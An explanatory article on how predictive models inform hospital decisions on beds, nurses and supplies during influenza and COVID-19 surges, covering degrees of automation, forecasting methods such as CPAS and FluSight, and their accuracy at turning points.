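# Predictive Models as Advisers in Hospital Resource Allocation During Outbreaks

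## What does a hospital allocate in an outbreak, and when does a model only advise?

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate how many patients will arrive, how long they will stay and what they will need. An outbreak of influenza or COVID-19 can bring in more patients than a hospital's usual staff, space and supplies can handle, which planners call a surge. Managers then have to decide how many beds to open, how many nurses to call in and where to send scarce equipment. Most of the software that helps them is decision support, which informs or recommends while a person decides. The central question about these systems is when that person adds something to the model's output.

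From January 8 to 13, 2026, UnityPoint Health-Des Moines, a group of hospitals in Iowa, postponed elective operations and procedures that required an overnight stay. At one of its hospitals, Methodist, positive influenza tests had risen from 18 to 176 between December 13 and January 3, according to Axios' *Des Moines emergency rooms fill up as flu cases spike* (2026). UnityPoint's statement, quoted in KJAN's *UnityPoint Health-Des Moines postpones elective surgeries due to high number of patients*, also cited record numbers of surgical cases. Wendy Woods-Swafford, the group's chief medical officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that on "any given day" the capacity trackers might show the hospitals 99% full with 80 holds. A hold is a patient who waits in the emergency department or a post-surgery recovery area because no inpatient bed is free.

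Postponing surgery that requires an overnight stay frees beds and nurses for people already waiting. Such surgery was also one of the few sources of demand that the leaders controlled, since they could not reschedule emergencies such as car crashes. The delay burdened the patients whose operations were moved. Hospitals use "elective" to mean scheduled, and the category often includes heart and cancer treatment. Woods-Swafford told Becker's Hospital Review that she did not know how the hospitals would have fared without the postponement.

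UnityPoint's influenza cases fell in the week of January 12, but the hospitals still held off scheduling elective work because cases might rise again. *Influenza activity increases in Iowa* (Andersen, 2026) reported that statewide infection rates dipped for a couple of weeks after the holidays and then climbed. The chief medical officer of a UnityPoint hospital in Cedar Rapids thought the peak had "probably" come in the last week of January. A reliable two-week forecast would have helped anyone choosing a date to restart surgery. Woods-Swafford described a simpler kind of forecasting, in which leaders asked physicians how much patient movement they expected that day.

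### Staff, space, supplies and systems

Emergency planners divide surge capacity into staff, space, supplies (often called "stuff") and systems. *A Multisite Investigation of Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Surge Capacity Management* (Post, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) credits this scheme to Barbisch and Koenig.

Staffing usually limits how many patients a hospital can treat, because a bed can't be used without a nurse. The average number of staffed beds in the United States fell from about 802,000 before the pandemic to 674,000 in the years after it, according to a study cited by Becker's Hospital Review. To find more nurses, a hospital can call back people who are off duty, draw on a float pool of nurses with no fixed ward, or ask nurses to care for sicker patients than they normally do. ASPR TRACIE's *Surge Concepts*, a chapter of the US government's guidebook for hospital emergencies,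 calls this last measure "step up" staffing. But *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a review of hospital command centers, points out that a nurse trained for one intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another without orientation. A model that treats nurses as interchangeable will therefore overstate what a hospital can do.

Space is easier to expand. A recovery room can temporarily serve as intensive care. During the same influenza season, Andrew Wallach of Bellevue Hospital in New York suggested heated tents outside emergency departments, and dedicated respiratory wards where isolation rooms run short (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Supplies include masks, ventilators and drugs. After shortages in earlier surges, many hospitals chose to stock at least three months of protective equipment.

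Systems are the procedures that coordinate the other three, such as rules for who may transfer a patient, who sees which numbers, and who can move a nurse between buildings. When Post and colleagues collected notable practices from COVID-19 at five US sites, 21 of the 32 concerned systems and one concerned space. The list came from discussions among 342 selected participants, so it shows which practices experienced people thought worth sharing, but not how well they worked. Michigan Medicine's *America doesn’t have enough hospital beds. This could help* reports that a command center and other operational changes improved bed use as much as 63 additional adult beds would have. This is the institution's own account, and it does not separate the command center's effect from that of the other changes. Predictive models are also part of systems. They don't add beds or nurses, so their value depends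 on whether they lead someone to move the existing ones sooner or to a better place.

A hospital stretches these resources in a rough order. According to ASPR TRACIE, it should first use its conventional spaces and usual staff, then turn to contingency measures, and only then to crisis measures. Contingency measures are unorthodox but give patients essentially equivalent care, while crisis measures put patients at significant risk. Crisis standards of care, the rules for giving out treatment when there is not enough for everyone who would normally receive it, apply only at the crisis stage. According to the guidebook, the purpose of surge planning is to widen the contingency stage. Advance warning helps with this because most contingency measures take hours or days to arrange.

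### Who decides, and how far ahead

The charge nurse runs a unit for one shift, deciding which patient goes in which room and whether the unit can take another, and plans only to the end of that shift. A bed manager or nursing supervisor works across the whole hospital and plans about a day ahead, comparing expected discharges with expected admissions. These two can manage an ordinary busy day without involving anyone else.

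When they cannot, the hospital activates its incident command, a temporary management team with fixed roles. The California Hospital Association's *Incident Response Guide* (2025) divides the team's work in an infectious-disease surge into three periods. In the first two hours, the director of medical care reviews the list of current patients and decides whether to discharge some and cancel appointments, while the logistics and planning staff work out how many extra people they need. Between two and twelve hours, the team reassesses supplies and keeps calling in staff. After twelve hours, it revises its plan and starts considering how to return to normal. An influenza season lasts much longer, so the team would have to repeat the cycle for weeks.

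A regional authority may operate above the hospital. ASPR TRACIE's *Medical Operations Coordination Centers (MOCC)/ Patient Load-Balancing* (2022) describes regional or statewide centers that direct patient movement and resources during a major response, chiefly by sending patients from overloaded hospitals to less burdened ones. A forecast has to cover the period its recipient is planning for. An estimate of next month's admissions doesn't help a charge nurse on a night shift, and a regional planner who wants to move ventilators between cities can do little with an estimate for the next eight hours.

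These people also make decisions about quantities, such as how many beds to open or masks to order, and about individual patients, such as who gets the one free bed. An error about quantity leaves beds empty or patients waiting, and managers can often correct it the next day, whereas an error about a patient affects that patient directly and may be impossible to correct. The two kinds of decision are connected. UnityPoint's leaders made a decision about quantity but carried it out through a rule about a class of patients, so particular people waited longer for surgery. A model that is good enough to guide decisions about quantity may be far from good enough to guide decisions about individual patients.

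### How COVID-19 spread the tools, and what their output means

Hospitals had predictive software before 2020. MercyOne in Des Moines had used one company's product for operating rooms, beds and nurse staffing for more than five years when it extended the system to handle COVID-19 transfers, innovationIOWA reported. During the pandemic, more senior people turned to such tools with more urgent questions. In March 2020 an executive at UnityPoint, MercyOne's neighbor, asked the data scientist Ben Cleveland whether the organization faced a tsunami or something manageable. Healthcare Innovation's *In Response to COVID-19, UnityPoint Health Goes All-In on Data Analytics* (2020) reports that his team tracked COVID-19 hospitalizations in each UnityPoint market, because testing data were too patchy to trust, and compared the local curves with scenarios from public university models. By late spring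 the analysts were also forecasting the day a given rural hospital would run out of masks.

Petanidis, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Emergency Response in Hospitals*, reviewed 142 articles on surges and found that the pandemic had prompted several new methods for forecasting hospital demand. According to Varghese, 71% of US hospitals used some form of predictive AI by 2026, mostly for single functions such as scheduling or billing. Only 68 of 6,093 had a fully operational AI command center, which links predictions to assigned follow-up across the hospital.

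Cleveland told his executives early on that the models had "huge confidence intervals", and many of them did predict more cases than eventually came. Managers need to know a few terms to use such output. Suppose a hospital has 45 beds for influenza patients, and on Monday a model estimates that it will most likely have 40 influenza inpatients on Friday, with a 95% prediction interval of 28 to 55. The forecast is the estimate for Friday. The prediction interval is the range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. Here the interval matters more than the single figure, because the hospital has enough beds for 40 patients but not for 55.

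Whether the manager should believe the interval depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often things happen. If the 95% intervals contained the true number on only 70% of days over a winter, the model was overconfident, and a manager who relied on them ran short more often than she expected.

"Open ten more beds" is a recommendation. It depends on both the forecast and a judgement about what the hospital would have to give up, so two hospitals with identical forecasts can reasonably make different decisions. One may have an idle ward. The other may have to cancel cancer operations to find the nurses, and may prefer to wait until Wednesday and look again. Staff override a model when they decide to do something other than what it recommends. For example, a bed manager might open only five beds because she has just heard by phone that a nearby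 nursing home will take back several patients on Thursday. The model did not have that information, though she may be right or wrong to give it so much weight.

### Five degrees of automation

Software can be more or less directly involved in an action. The clearest difference between these levels is what happens when nobody responds to what the software displays.

| Degree | What the software does | If no person responds |
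|---|---|---|
| Showing data | Displays current patients, beds and staff | Nothing happens |
| Forecasting | Estimates what the hospital will need | Nothing happens |
| Recommending | Proposes a particular action | Nothing happens |
| Acting unless stopped | Starts an action that staff can cancel | The action goes ahead |
| Acting alone | Acts without asking | The action has already happened |

The first three keep a human in the loop: no action follows until a person approves or takes it.

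The American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (2026) describes a system of the first degree at Sutter Health in California, a dashboard of emergency department volumes, bed requests, occupancy and blocked beds across its hospitals. The dashboard also includes expected discharges, so showing and forecasting are not sharply separate. UnityPoint-Des Moines moved to the second degree when it adopted software that predicts each patient's discharge date and the likely obstacles to it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UnityPoint Health inks AI partnership to accelerate discharges, triage hospital services*. CPAS, a British system that forecast demand for intensive care during COVID-19, is also of the second degree.

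Iowa's COVID-19 transfer line reached the third of these degrees. Its software pooled data from more than 120 hospitals and recommended the nearest suitable one for each patient, according to a company release on GlobeNewswire, *MercyOne Leverages Hospital IQ to Support State-Wide COVID-19 Hospital Transfer Line* (2020). One product can span several degrees. Managers at UCHealth in Colorado wanted software that would show today's beds, predict tomorrow's and prescribe interventions, according to Healthcare Innovation's *At UCHealth, Reengineering Bed Capacity Management in Real Time*.

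The nearest hospital example of the fourth degree is a standing rule that involves no model. ASPR TRACIE advises that when a hospital declares a mass-casualty incident, it should call back emergency and critical care staff automatically, and the command center should then release anyone it doesn't need. A person still makes the declaration. If a forecast crossing some threshold triggered it instead, the model would act unless someone stopped it.

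Examples of the fifth are small so far. In Health Catalyst's *Real time Length of Stay Predictive Model Saves 5000 Hours of Nursing Labor*, a vendor's case study, UnityPoint's software supplies discharge estimates that staff used to enter by hand. The software provides the date on its own, and people still allocate the beds, although they plan around that date. Varghese recommends going further, with transfer protocols that automatically direct patients from poorly resourced hospitals to those with room.

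### When "a human decides" is true only on paper

The third degree is where practice can most easily differ from how the arrangement is described. Take a coordinator on a line like Iowa's, in a week when the state is recording upwards of 5,000 cases a day. The software names a hospital and she approves it. The decision is formally hers, but to actually make it she would need information to weigh against the recommendation, such as word from the receiving ward that its night respiratory therapist is out sick. She would also need the time to find that out and the authority to send the patient elsewhere. If everything she knows about beds in the state comes through the same software, she has no independent basis for rejecting the recommendation, and her approval is a formality. Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, makes this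 worse, but the problem would exist without it.

Local rules can also change the degree, even when the software and its label stay the same. If staff must write a justification for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it, the third degree begins to work like the fourth. Similarly, a bare forecast can become an instruction if hospital policy requires canceling surgery when predicted occupancy exceeds 95%.

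A manager cannot tell from the number of overrides whether a model is excellent or whether it is poor and staff have stopped checking its advice, because staff will seldom reject the advice in either case.

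## How does a model forecast beds, staff and supplies?

Most hospital forecasts begin by estimating how many patients will arrive, how many will need a particular kind of care, and for how long. Software or a planner then converts those estimates into the beds, nurses and supplies needed. Errors can enter at each step, so a manager deciding whether to rely on a forecast can start by checking its data and assumptions. Hospital staff are well placed to notice some of the errors.

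### CPAS: from infections to intensive care

In *CPAS*, Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) describe how they built the British system's forecasts of intensive-care demand. One part of the system forecast each hospital's daily admissions up to 30 days ahead. Another estimated each patient's risk of entering intensive care on each day after admission. A simulation combined the admissions forecasts with the risk estimates.

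The connection between them is a sum. Let $A(t)$ be the number of COVID-19 patients a hospital admits on day $t$. Let $Y_i(k)$ equal 1 if patient $i$ enters intensive care $k$ days after admission, and 0 otherwise. The number of patients who enter intensive care on a later day $t'$ is then

$$\text{inflow}(t') = \sum_{t<t'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{A(t)} Y_i(t'-t)$$

The inner sum counts the patients admitted on one day who enter intensive care on day $t'$. The outer sum adds these counts over all earlier days. In a forecast, probabilities replace the ones and zeros. Suppose a new ward admits 40 patients on Monday, 50 on Tuesday and 60 on Wednesday, and that a patient has a 6% chance of entering intensive care one day after admission, 4% after two days and 2% after three. The expected inflow on Thursday is 60 × 0.06 + 50 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.02, or 6.4 patients. These patients are all already in the hospital,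 but a forecast for three weeks ahead depends mostly on people who have not yet arrived, many of whom may not yet be infected.

The developers of CPAS based its admissions forecasts on an epidemic model that divides the population around a hospital into five groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious, hospitalized, and recovered or dead outside the hospital. New infections depend on the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infectious people, and on the contact rate, which is how often people meet. Growth therefore accelerates early in an outbreak and slows as fewer susceptible people remain. CPAS estimated the contact rate from Google data on visits to six kinds of places, such as workplaces and parks. No single hospital had much data in March 2020, so the developers fitted one relation between mobility and contact to data from all 94 hospitals.

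They then adjusted the epidemic curve to each hospital's own admissions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve and estimates its uncertainty. An epidemic model alone produces a single path and is inaccurate when its equations fit badly, while nothing in a flexible curve alone makes it flatten after rapid growth. In the week from March 23, before the peak, the combined method's forecasts of national daily admissions were off by 14 on average, compared with 44 for the curve alone and 63 for the epidemic model alone. At individual hospitals, the simpler methods were sometimes more accurate.

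To estimate each patient's risk, CPAS used a separate statistical model for each day after admission. Each model used inputs such as age, sex and existing illnesses to estimate the chance that a patient would enter intensive care on that day, given that the patient had not done so before. If this chance is 10% on day one and 5% on day two, the probability at admission of entering on day two is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The developers trained each day's model only on patients whose outcome for that day they knew, because a patient admitted a week ago has no outcome for day ten yet. They retrained all the models daily as new records came in.

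Forecasting demand requires accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of patients. If a model doubled every patient's risk, it would still rank the sickest first, but it would also double the number of beds forecast. CPAS therefore included a step to calibrate the probabilities.

Because nobody knew the ages and illnesses of future patients, the simulation drew imaginary ones from the records of people already admitted in the area, matching the number of admissions forecast for each day. It gave each patient a daily risk of entering intensive care, used a random draw to decide whether and when that happened, and counted the results. Repeating this many times produced a range of results. The method works only if future patients resemble recent ones. If an outbreak moved from nursing homes to a university, the simulated patients would be too old and too sick until the records reflected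 the change, which a local doctor might notice sooner.

### Why users supplied their own view of the future

The contact rate next month depends on decisions governments have not yet made. If ministers close schools next week, people will meet less, but past data can't show whether ministers will do it. CPAS therefore let users enter future mobility levels, based on what they knew or expected of policy, and forecast admissions from those levels. By default, the software assumed mobility would stay at its average over the previous seven days.

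When choosing a path for mobility, a user could supply information that the model lacked, though a hospital manager may know no more about government plans than anyone else who reads the news. The prediction interval covered the uncertainty in admissions if mobility followed the chosen path, but not the chance that it would follow a different one. A planner who feared an early end to the lockdown therefore had to run the forecast again with that assumption.

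Qian and colleagues give the example of a hospital in central London whose intensive-care unit was almost full on March 23, 2020. Its managers were considering converting general wards and sending patients to the Nightingale, a hospital built for London's surge. CPAS projected that, if mobility stayed at its lockdown level, the hospital would need room for 35 more intensive-care patients by mid-April, with a range of 20 to 50. The hospital admitted 42 and managed by converting wards. The result fell inside the range, but a hospital that had prepared for exactly 35 could have run short. The developers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often the ranges held elsewhere.

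### Adding up the patients in an emergency department

A bed manager planning tonight's admissions needs a much shorter forecast, and many of the patients who will need beds are already in the emergency department. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes such a forecast, built at University College London Hospitals using 109,465 emergency visits from before the pandemic. Four times a day, the software emails bed planners forecasts for the next four and eight hours.

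It first estimates each patient's probability of admission. The developers trained 12 models, each for patients who had spent a different length of time in the department, because the useful information changes during a visit. Age and means of arrival matter most at the start. Later, the models rely more on laboratory results and requests for specialists. Missing data can also be informative, since staff take frequent measurements from a patient in the resuscitation area and may take none from one in the waiting room.

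A patient who is almost certain to be admitted may still be waiting when the eight hours are over. The software therefore uses the waiting times of earlier patients to estimate the chance that each admission will happen within the period. It then combines these chances into a probability for each possible number of admissions. It also estimates how many people who have not yet arrived will be admitted before the period ends, using a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events. The average of this distribution depends on the time of day, the season and whether it is a weekend.

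On test days before the pandemic, the forecast for the eight hours after 4 p.m. was off by an average of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for the hospital's usual method, a six-week rolling average. The gap between the two methods was smaller during COVID-19, when waiting times for admission varied so much that the developers had to estimate them from only the previous six weeks. They could replace this step without rebuilding the rest of the model.

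### Five patients, and what links them

Suppose five people in the department have admission probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and doctors will decide on all of them within the period. The expected number of admissions is the sum of the probabilities, 2.4. A manager with three free beds also needs to know the chance that more than three people will need one.

The chance that all five people need a bed is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.0063. Exactly four need a bed if just one of the five goes home, and the probabilities of those five cases add up to 0.0916. Three beds are therefore enough with probability 1 − 0.0063 − 0.0916, or 0.902, and four are enough with probability 1 − 0.0063, or 0.994.

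Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence, meaning that learning whether one patient needs a bed doesn't change the probability that another will. This assumption can fail in an outbreak. Suppose all five patients have the same infection, and it is equally likely to be a severe strain or a mild one. With the severe strain, their probabilities of needing a bed are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. With the mild strain, they are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. Each patient's average probability and the expected total of 2.4 beds are the same as before. But the patients now tend to need beds together, so the chance that three beds are too few doubles from about 10% to 20%.

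| Free beds | Chance they suffice: independent patients | Chance they suffice: same infection, strain unknown | Chance they suffice: independent patients plus one expected new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.971 | 0.807 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 |

The last column also includes new admissions, which follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one. Three beds would then be enough only a little more than half the time, but a manager who counted only the people already in the department would think they were enough nine times in ten.

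Correlation between patients' outcomes matters more in larger groups. If 100 people each have an independent 30% chance of admission, the chance of more than 40 admissions is about 1%. If the chance is instead either 20% for everyone or 40% for everyone, with equal probability, the expected number is still 30, but the chance of more than 40 rises to about 23%. The forecast of the total can therefore be badly overconfident even when every individual probability is well calibrated.

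On pre-pandemic days, the combined probabilities at University College London Hospitals closely matched the number of patients admitted, so links between patients seem to have done little to reduce the forecasts' accuracy in ordinary conditions. During an outbreak, a triage nurse may learn that several patients came from the same nursing home before their records show the connection. She then has a specific reason to plan for a wider range of admissions than the software shows.

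Forecasting from a ward's past patient totals accounts for patients falling ill together, because the totals already include that effect. Johnson, Naik and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* to predict the beds needed on COVID-19 wards at two Vancouver hospitals up to about seven days ahead. Some versions also used earlier community case counts and test positivity. The method needs little data, and the developers put it in an online tool for staff with no training in forecasting. However, a ward's past totals contain no information about who is in the emergency department now.

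### From admissions to occupied beds

When conditions are steady, the average number of occupied beds equals admissions per day multiplied by the average stay in days. Krauthammer (2025), *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload*, provides figures to check this from eight wards at the University Hospital Zürich. One neurology ward treated 6,858 patients in five years, or about 3.8 a day, and the average stay was 15 eight-hour shifts, or five days. Multiplying the two gives 19 occupied beds, which matches the median number of patients on the ward.

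The same rule shows how sensitive a bed forecast is to the length of stay. With an inflow of 6.4 intensive-care patients a day and an average stay of 2.8 days, a hospital needs about 18 beds. If a new disease kept patients in intensive care for ten days, the same inflow would fill 64 beds. Early in an outbreak, doctors can't know the average stay, because the patients who will stay longest are still in the hospital.

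Admissions change from day to day in a surge, so planners have to count the patients who remain from each earlier day. Suppose a hospital admits 10, 12, 14, 17 and 20 patients on five successive days, and each occupies a bed for exactly five days. On the fifth day it has 73 occupied beds. If admissions then stay at 20 a day, occupancy still climbs to 100 over the next four days, so it is too early for a manager to relax when admissions level off.

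### From patients to nurses

The simplest conversion uses a ratio. The highest level of intensive care in the UK requires one nurse for each patient, so 18 such patients need 18 nurses on duty at all times, or 54 eight-hour shifts a day. A ratio is harder to apply on general wards, where one patient may need far more care than another.

Many English hospitals use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which nurses assign each patient to a category of need. Each category has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, allowing for leave and sickness. The ward's requirement is the sum of its patients' multipliers. *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, 2025) reports an average of 1.64 posts per patient in test data from one English hospital. At that average, a ward of 20 patients needs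 32.8 posts, though far fewer staff are on duty at any one time.

Sorting patients into categories takes nurses' time, so Meredith built a model that estimates the result from routine records such as age, diagnoses and the first set of vital signs. Its average error was 0.078 posts per patient, or about 1.6 posts on a ward of 20 patients. It tended to underestimate the workload where it was highest, especially on the surgical high-care and kidney transplant wards. An outbreak that fills general wards with sicker patients could produce the same error on a larger scale, so a senior nurse who can see how sick the patients are has good reason to correct the estimate.

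Another approach measures nursing time. In Zürich, nurses record their activities, each with a standard number of minutes that they can usually adjust. Krauthammer counts 360 recorded minutes as roughly one nurse for one shift. The urology ward, with about 20 patients, averaged 2,307 minutes on the early shift, or 6.4 nurses, and 1,005 minutes at night, or 2.8. Ten more urology patients would therefore need about three more nurses on the early shift. Each patient in the neurology intermediate-care unit required more than twice as many minutes, so ten more patients there would need nearly seven more nurses, a difference that a forecast of beds alone would miss.

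Krauthammer's model predicted the workload three days ahead with an average error of 259 minutes, compared with 345 minutes for a forecast that assumed no change. It was much worse at predicting sudden increases, identifying only 24.5% of the 1,646 cases in which the workload rose by at least one nurse's worth. When it did predict a rise, it was right about three-quarters of the time. A manager could reasonably call in staff when the model predicts a rise, but the lack of such a prediction would be a poor reason to send staff home.

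The recorded minutes also cover only the care that nurses gave and documented, which may be less than patients needed. On a badly understaffed shift, nurses may leave some care undone and some of the rest unrecorded. A model trained on those shifts can underestimate the workload in the next crisis, and a hospital that staffs to the prediction will produce more records that understate patients' needs.

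### From patients to supplies

To forecast demand for supplies that get used up, planners multiply patient-days by use per patient-day. A patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day. If 30 influenza patients each require 20 gowns a day, the hospital uses 600 a day, and a stock of 4,200 lasts seven days. If the number of patients instead rises by about 20% a day, from 30 to 36, 43, 52 and 62, the same stock runs out on the fifth day. In 2020, UnityPoint used forecasts to answer this kind of question about masks.

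The figure for use per patient-day is itself an assumption. Grouping infected patients in one ward may let a nurse see several of them in the same gown, and staff often ration a supply once they hear it is short. The storeroom manager may know about these changes days before they affect the average.

A model forecasts ventilators the same way as beds, because a hospital can reuse them. The number in use depends on how many patients start ventilation each day and how long they stay on it.

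Errors at each step of the forecast multiply. If admissions run 20% above the forecast and patients also stay 20% longer than expected, the hospital needs 44% more beds than planned. It also needs 44% more nurses and gowns, even if its staffing ratio and estimate of gown use are correct.

### Simulated patients who compete for beds and staff

CPAS estimated how many patients would need intensive care, regardless of how many beds were free. It could not show what would happen to patients left without a bed when a unit filled up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, simulate patients who have to share a fixed number of beds, nurses and doctors.

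One simulation uses a neural network trained on hospital records from Boston that included 94,444 intensive-care stays. The network estimates what may happen next to a patient, based on their measurements and treatments so far. The simulation draws one possibility at random, adds it to the patient's history and repeats the process to produce one possible course for the whole stay. Many simulated patients then enter the same unit. When one starts breathing support, for example, a nurse and two doctors are assigned tasks, which wait if those staff are busy.

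In one simulation, Li and colleagues sent 64 patients to a unit with one nurse and two doctors on duty. Increasing the number of beds from 16 to 64 eliminated the wait for a bed, which had averaged 50 to 57 hours. However, patients then waited longer for care once they had a bed, with the average wait for a routine task rising from about 1.4 hours to between 3.6 and 4.6. No real unit would run 64 intensive-care beds with one nurse, so these numbers are not a guide to actual waits. The researchers also took the times for each task from published ranges, because the Boston records do not include staff schedules or queues. The simulation is more useful for comparing plans, such as adding beds with and without nurses.

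The network also uses a patient's history in a way that simpler models do not. Two patients may each need support for one organ, but one needed none an hour ago, while the other needed it for two organs and is improving. A simple model that records only the current level of support predicts the same prospects for both. In 404 matched pairs, patients who were getting worse were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be off support within 24 hours than those who were improving, and the network predicted a difference of 6.4 points. The real difference is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 13 points.

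The network's added complexity did not improve forecasts of occupied beds. Its average error in the share of patients at each level of support was 1.58 percentage points, compared with 1.24 for the better of two simple models. The network also overestimated the share of patients started on breathing support, at 44% against 30% in the real records. Its main benefit is that, once trained, it can be used for many planning questions, whereas researchers would have to design a new simple model for each.

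### Language models as a source of inputs

Much of what staff know about an outbreak exists only in words, such as a message that a nursing home has stopped taking patients back. Standard forecasting methods need numbers. At least in principle, a language model can turn such text into numbers that these methods can use.

Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested a version of this idea on weekly COVID-19 hospitalizations in 60 Pennsylvania counties. The language model, which they present as an encoder of context, passed on only three predicted numbers for the following week: adult intensive-care beds, ventilator use, and internet searches about loss of smell and taste. A conventional statistical model then used these to forecast hospitalizations. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether messages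 from staff would improve a forecast.

In the counties with the most hospitalizations, the average error was 18.8%, compared with 26.1% when the statistical model used the recorded values of the same three indicators. But repeating the previous week's number gave an error of 17.9%, and exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend, gave 15.5%. Repetition did comparatively well partly because the counties reported 14-day averages, which change slowly.

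Makkuni and Joshi also found that forecasts from almost every method they examined, with or without a language model, trailed actual changes by about a week. The forecasts would have given a planner who already had the latest count almost no advance warning of a surge.

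## How accurate are the forecasts, and when do they fail?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight in every season but one since 2013–14. Teams submit forecasts each week before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't adjust their models to fit it. In 2025–26, 34 teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for the states and the whole country. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compares the 39 models that covered at least 75% of the required forecasts.

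Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first. Google built the model with a system that Aygün and colleagues (2025) describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. In this system, a language model writes many versions of a forecasting program, and a search procedure keeps building on those that score best.

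The CDC's official forecast, an ensemble that takes the median of many models' forecasts, came seventh. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors. A hospital that relied on the ensemble had somewhat less accurate forecasts than the winner's, but in November it could not have known which model would win. Rankings can change a great deal from one season to the next. The Influpaint model, described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), came 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and was among the top models a year later, after its developers had improved it. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that no type of model was consistently best, but ensembles did better overall.

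### How the CDC scores a forecast

The CDC uses the weighted interval score, which measures how far a whole set of prediction intervals was from the truth. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast has a median $m$ and $K$ intervals, each running from $l_k$ to $u_k$, and the true number turns out to be $y$. Let $\alpha_k$ be the probability that the truth lies outside interval $k$, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and let $d_k$ be the distance from $y$ to the interval, or zero if $y$ lies inside it. Then

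$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left[\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(u_k-l_k) + d_k\right)\right]$$

A forecaster loses points for wide intervals and for intervals that miss the actual value. Two forecasts of Friday's influenza inpatients can therefore score differently even if both have a median of 40.

| | Confident forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
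| 50% interval | 36 to 45 | 30 to 52 |
| 95% interval | 28 to 55 | 15 to 75 |
| Score if there are 42 patients | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Score if there are 60 patients | 13.2 | 10.0 |

If 42 patients come in nine weeks out of ten and 60 come in the other, the confident forecaster averages 2.7 and the cautious one 3.9, so the confident forecaster ranks higher. Yet a hospital that prepared for the top of its 95% interval would have been five beds short in the week with 60 patients. The formula also treats ten patients too many the same as ten too few, although having too few beds usually hurts a hospital more. A high rank is good evidence of accuracy over a season, but a manager also needs to know how the model did in the worst weeks.

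The CDC divides each model's average score by that of a baseline, which repeats the previous week's admissions. A result below 1 means the model beat the baseline. In 2025–26, 12 of the 39 models, including the ensemble, consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline across all weeks and places in 2021–22.

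The evaluations also measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. Influpaint's forecasts were overconfident in 2023–24, when its 90% intervals contained the true number only 71.7% of the time.

### The weeks that mattered most

Influenza admissions in the United States began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. According to the CDC, the ensemble forecast's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the increase in late December or the decrease in mid-January.

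Errors at these turning points are especially harmful because managers have to change something then. While admissions are steady, a manager can plan from this week's count and hardly needs a forecast. Before a rise, she needs time to find more nurses, especially in late December. If a forecast misses the fall, the hospital may keep beds empty and postpone surgery for longer than necessary. A model may therefore be of little use if it fails in the four weeks when the hospital has to act, even if it is accurate in the other 20.

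Experts didn't recognize the peak either. On January 5, 2026, when the latest data ran to December 27, Robert Hopkins of the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases said the steady increases suggested "we've got the peak ahead of us" (Los Angeles Times, *Flu season surged in U.S. over holidays*, 2026). Eric Ascher, a New York physician, expected the peak in "at least another week or two" (Mahatole, *CDC says 2025-26 flu season 'moderately severe' as cases hit 11 million*). National admissions had already peaked in the last week of data available to them, but they couldn't tell from rising counts alone that the latest would be the highest.

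Even with a perfect national forecast, UnityPoint's leaders in Iowa might not have known when to restart surgery, because influenza probably peaked there about a month later than in the country as a whole.

*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time test of eight models of doctor visits and hospitalizations for acute respiratory infections. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. However, many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. For severe infections in hospital, they predicted that the decline would start in late January, but it started in mid-February. A hospital that relied on them to restart surgery would have done so about two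 weeks too soon. Since the American ensemble missed a fall that came and many German models predicted one too early, managers can't correct the forecasts by always expecting the peak earlier, or always later, than predicted.

Forecasting is difficult partly because models rely on what past seasons had in common. Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University told KJZZ (*This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective*, 2026) that his model draws on three patterns: a virus tends to circulate at the same time each year, neighboring states have similar outbreaks, and states tend to have large or small seasons together. It was the top individual model in two of its first three FluSight seasons. An early season breaks the first pattern, and Fox expected the 2026–27 season to be early and fast. He wants to add data on influenza variants, which might help in winters like 2025–26,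 when a new variant dominated.

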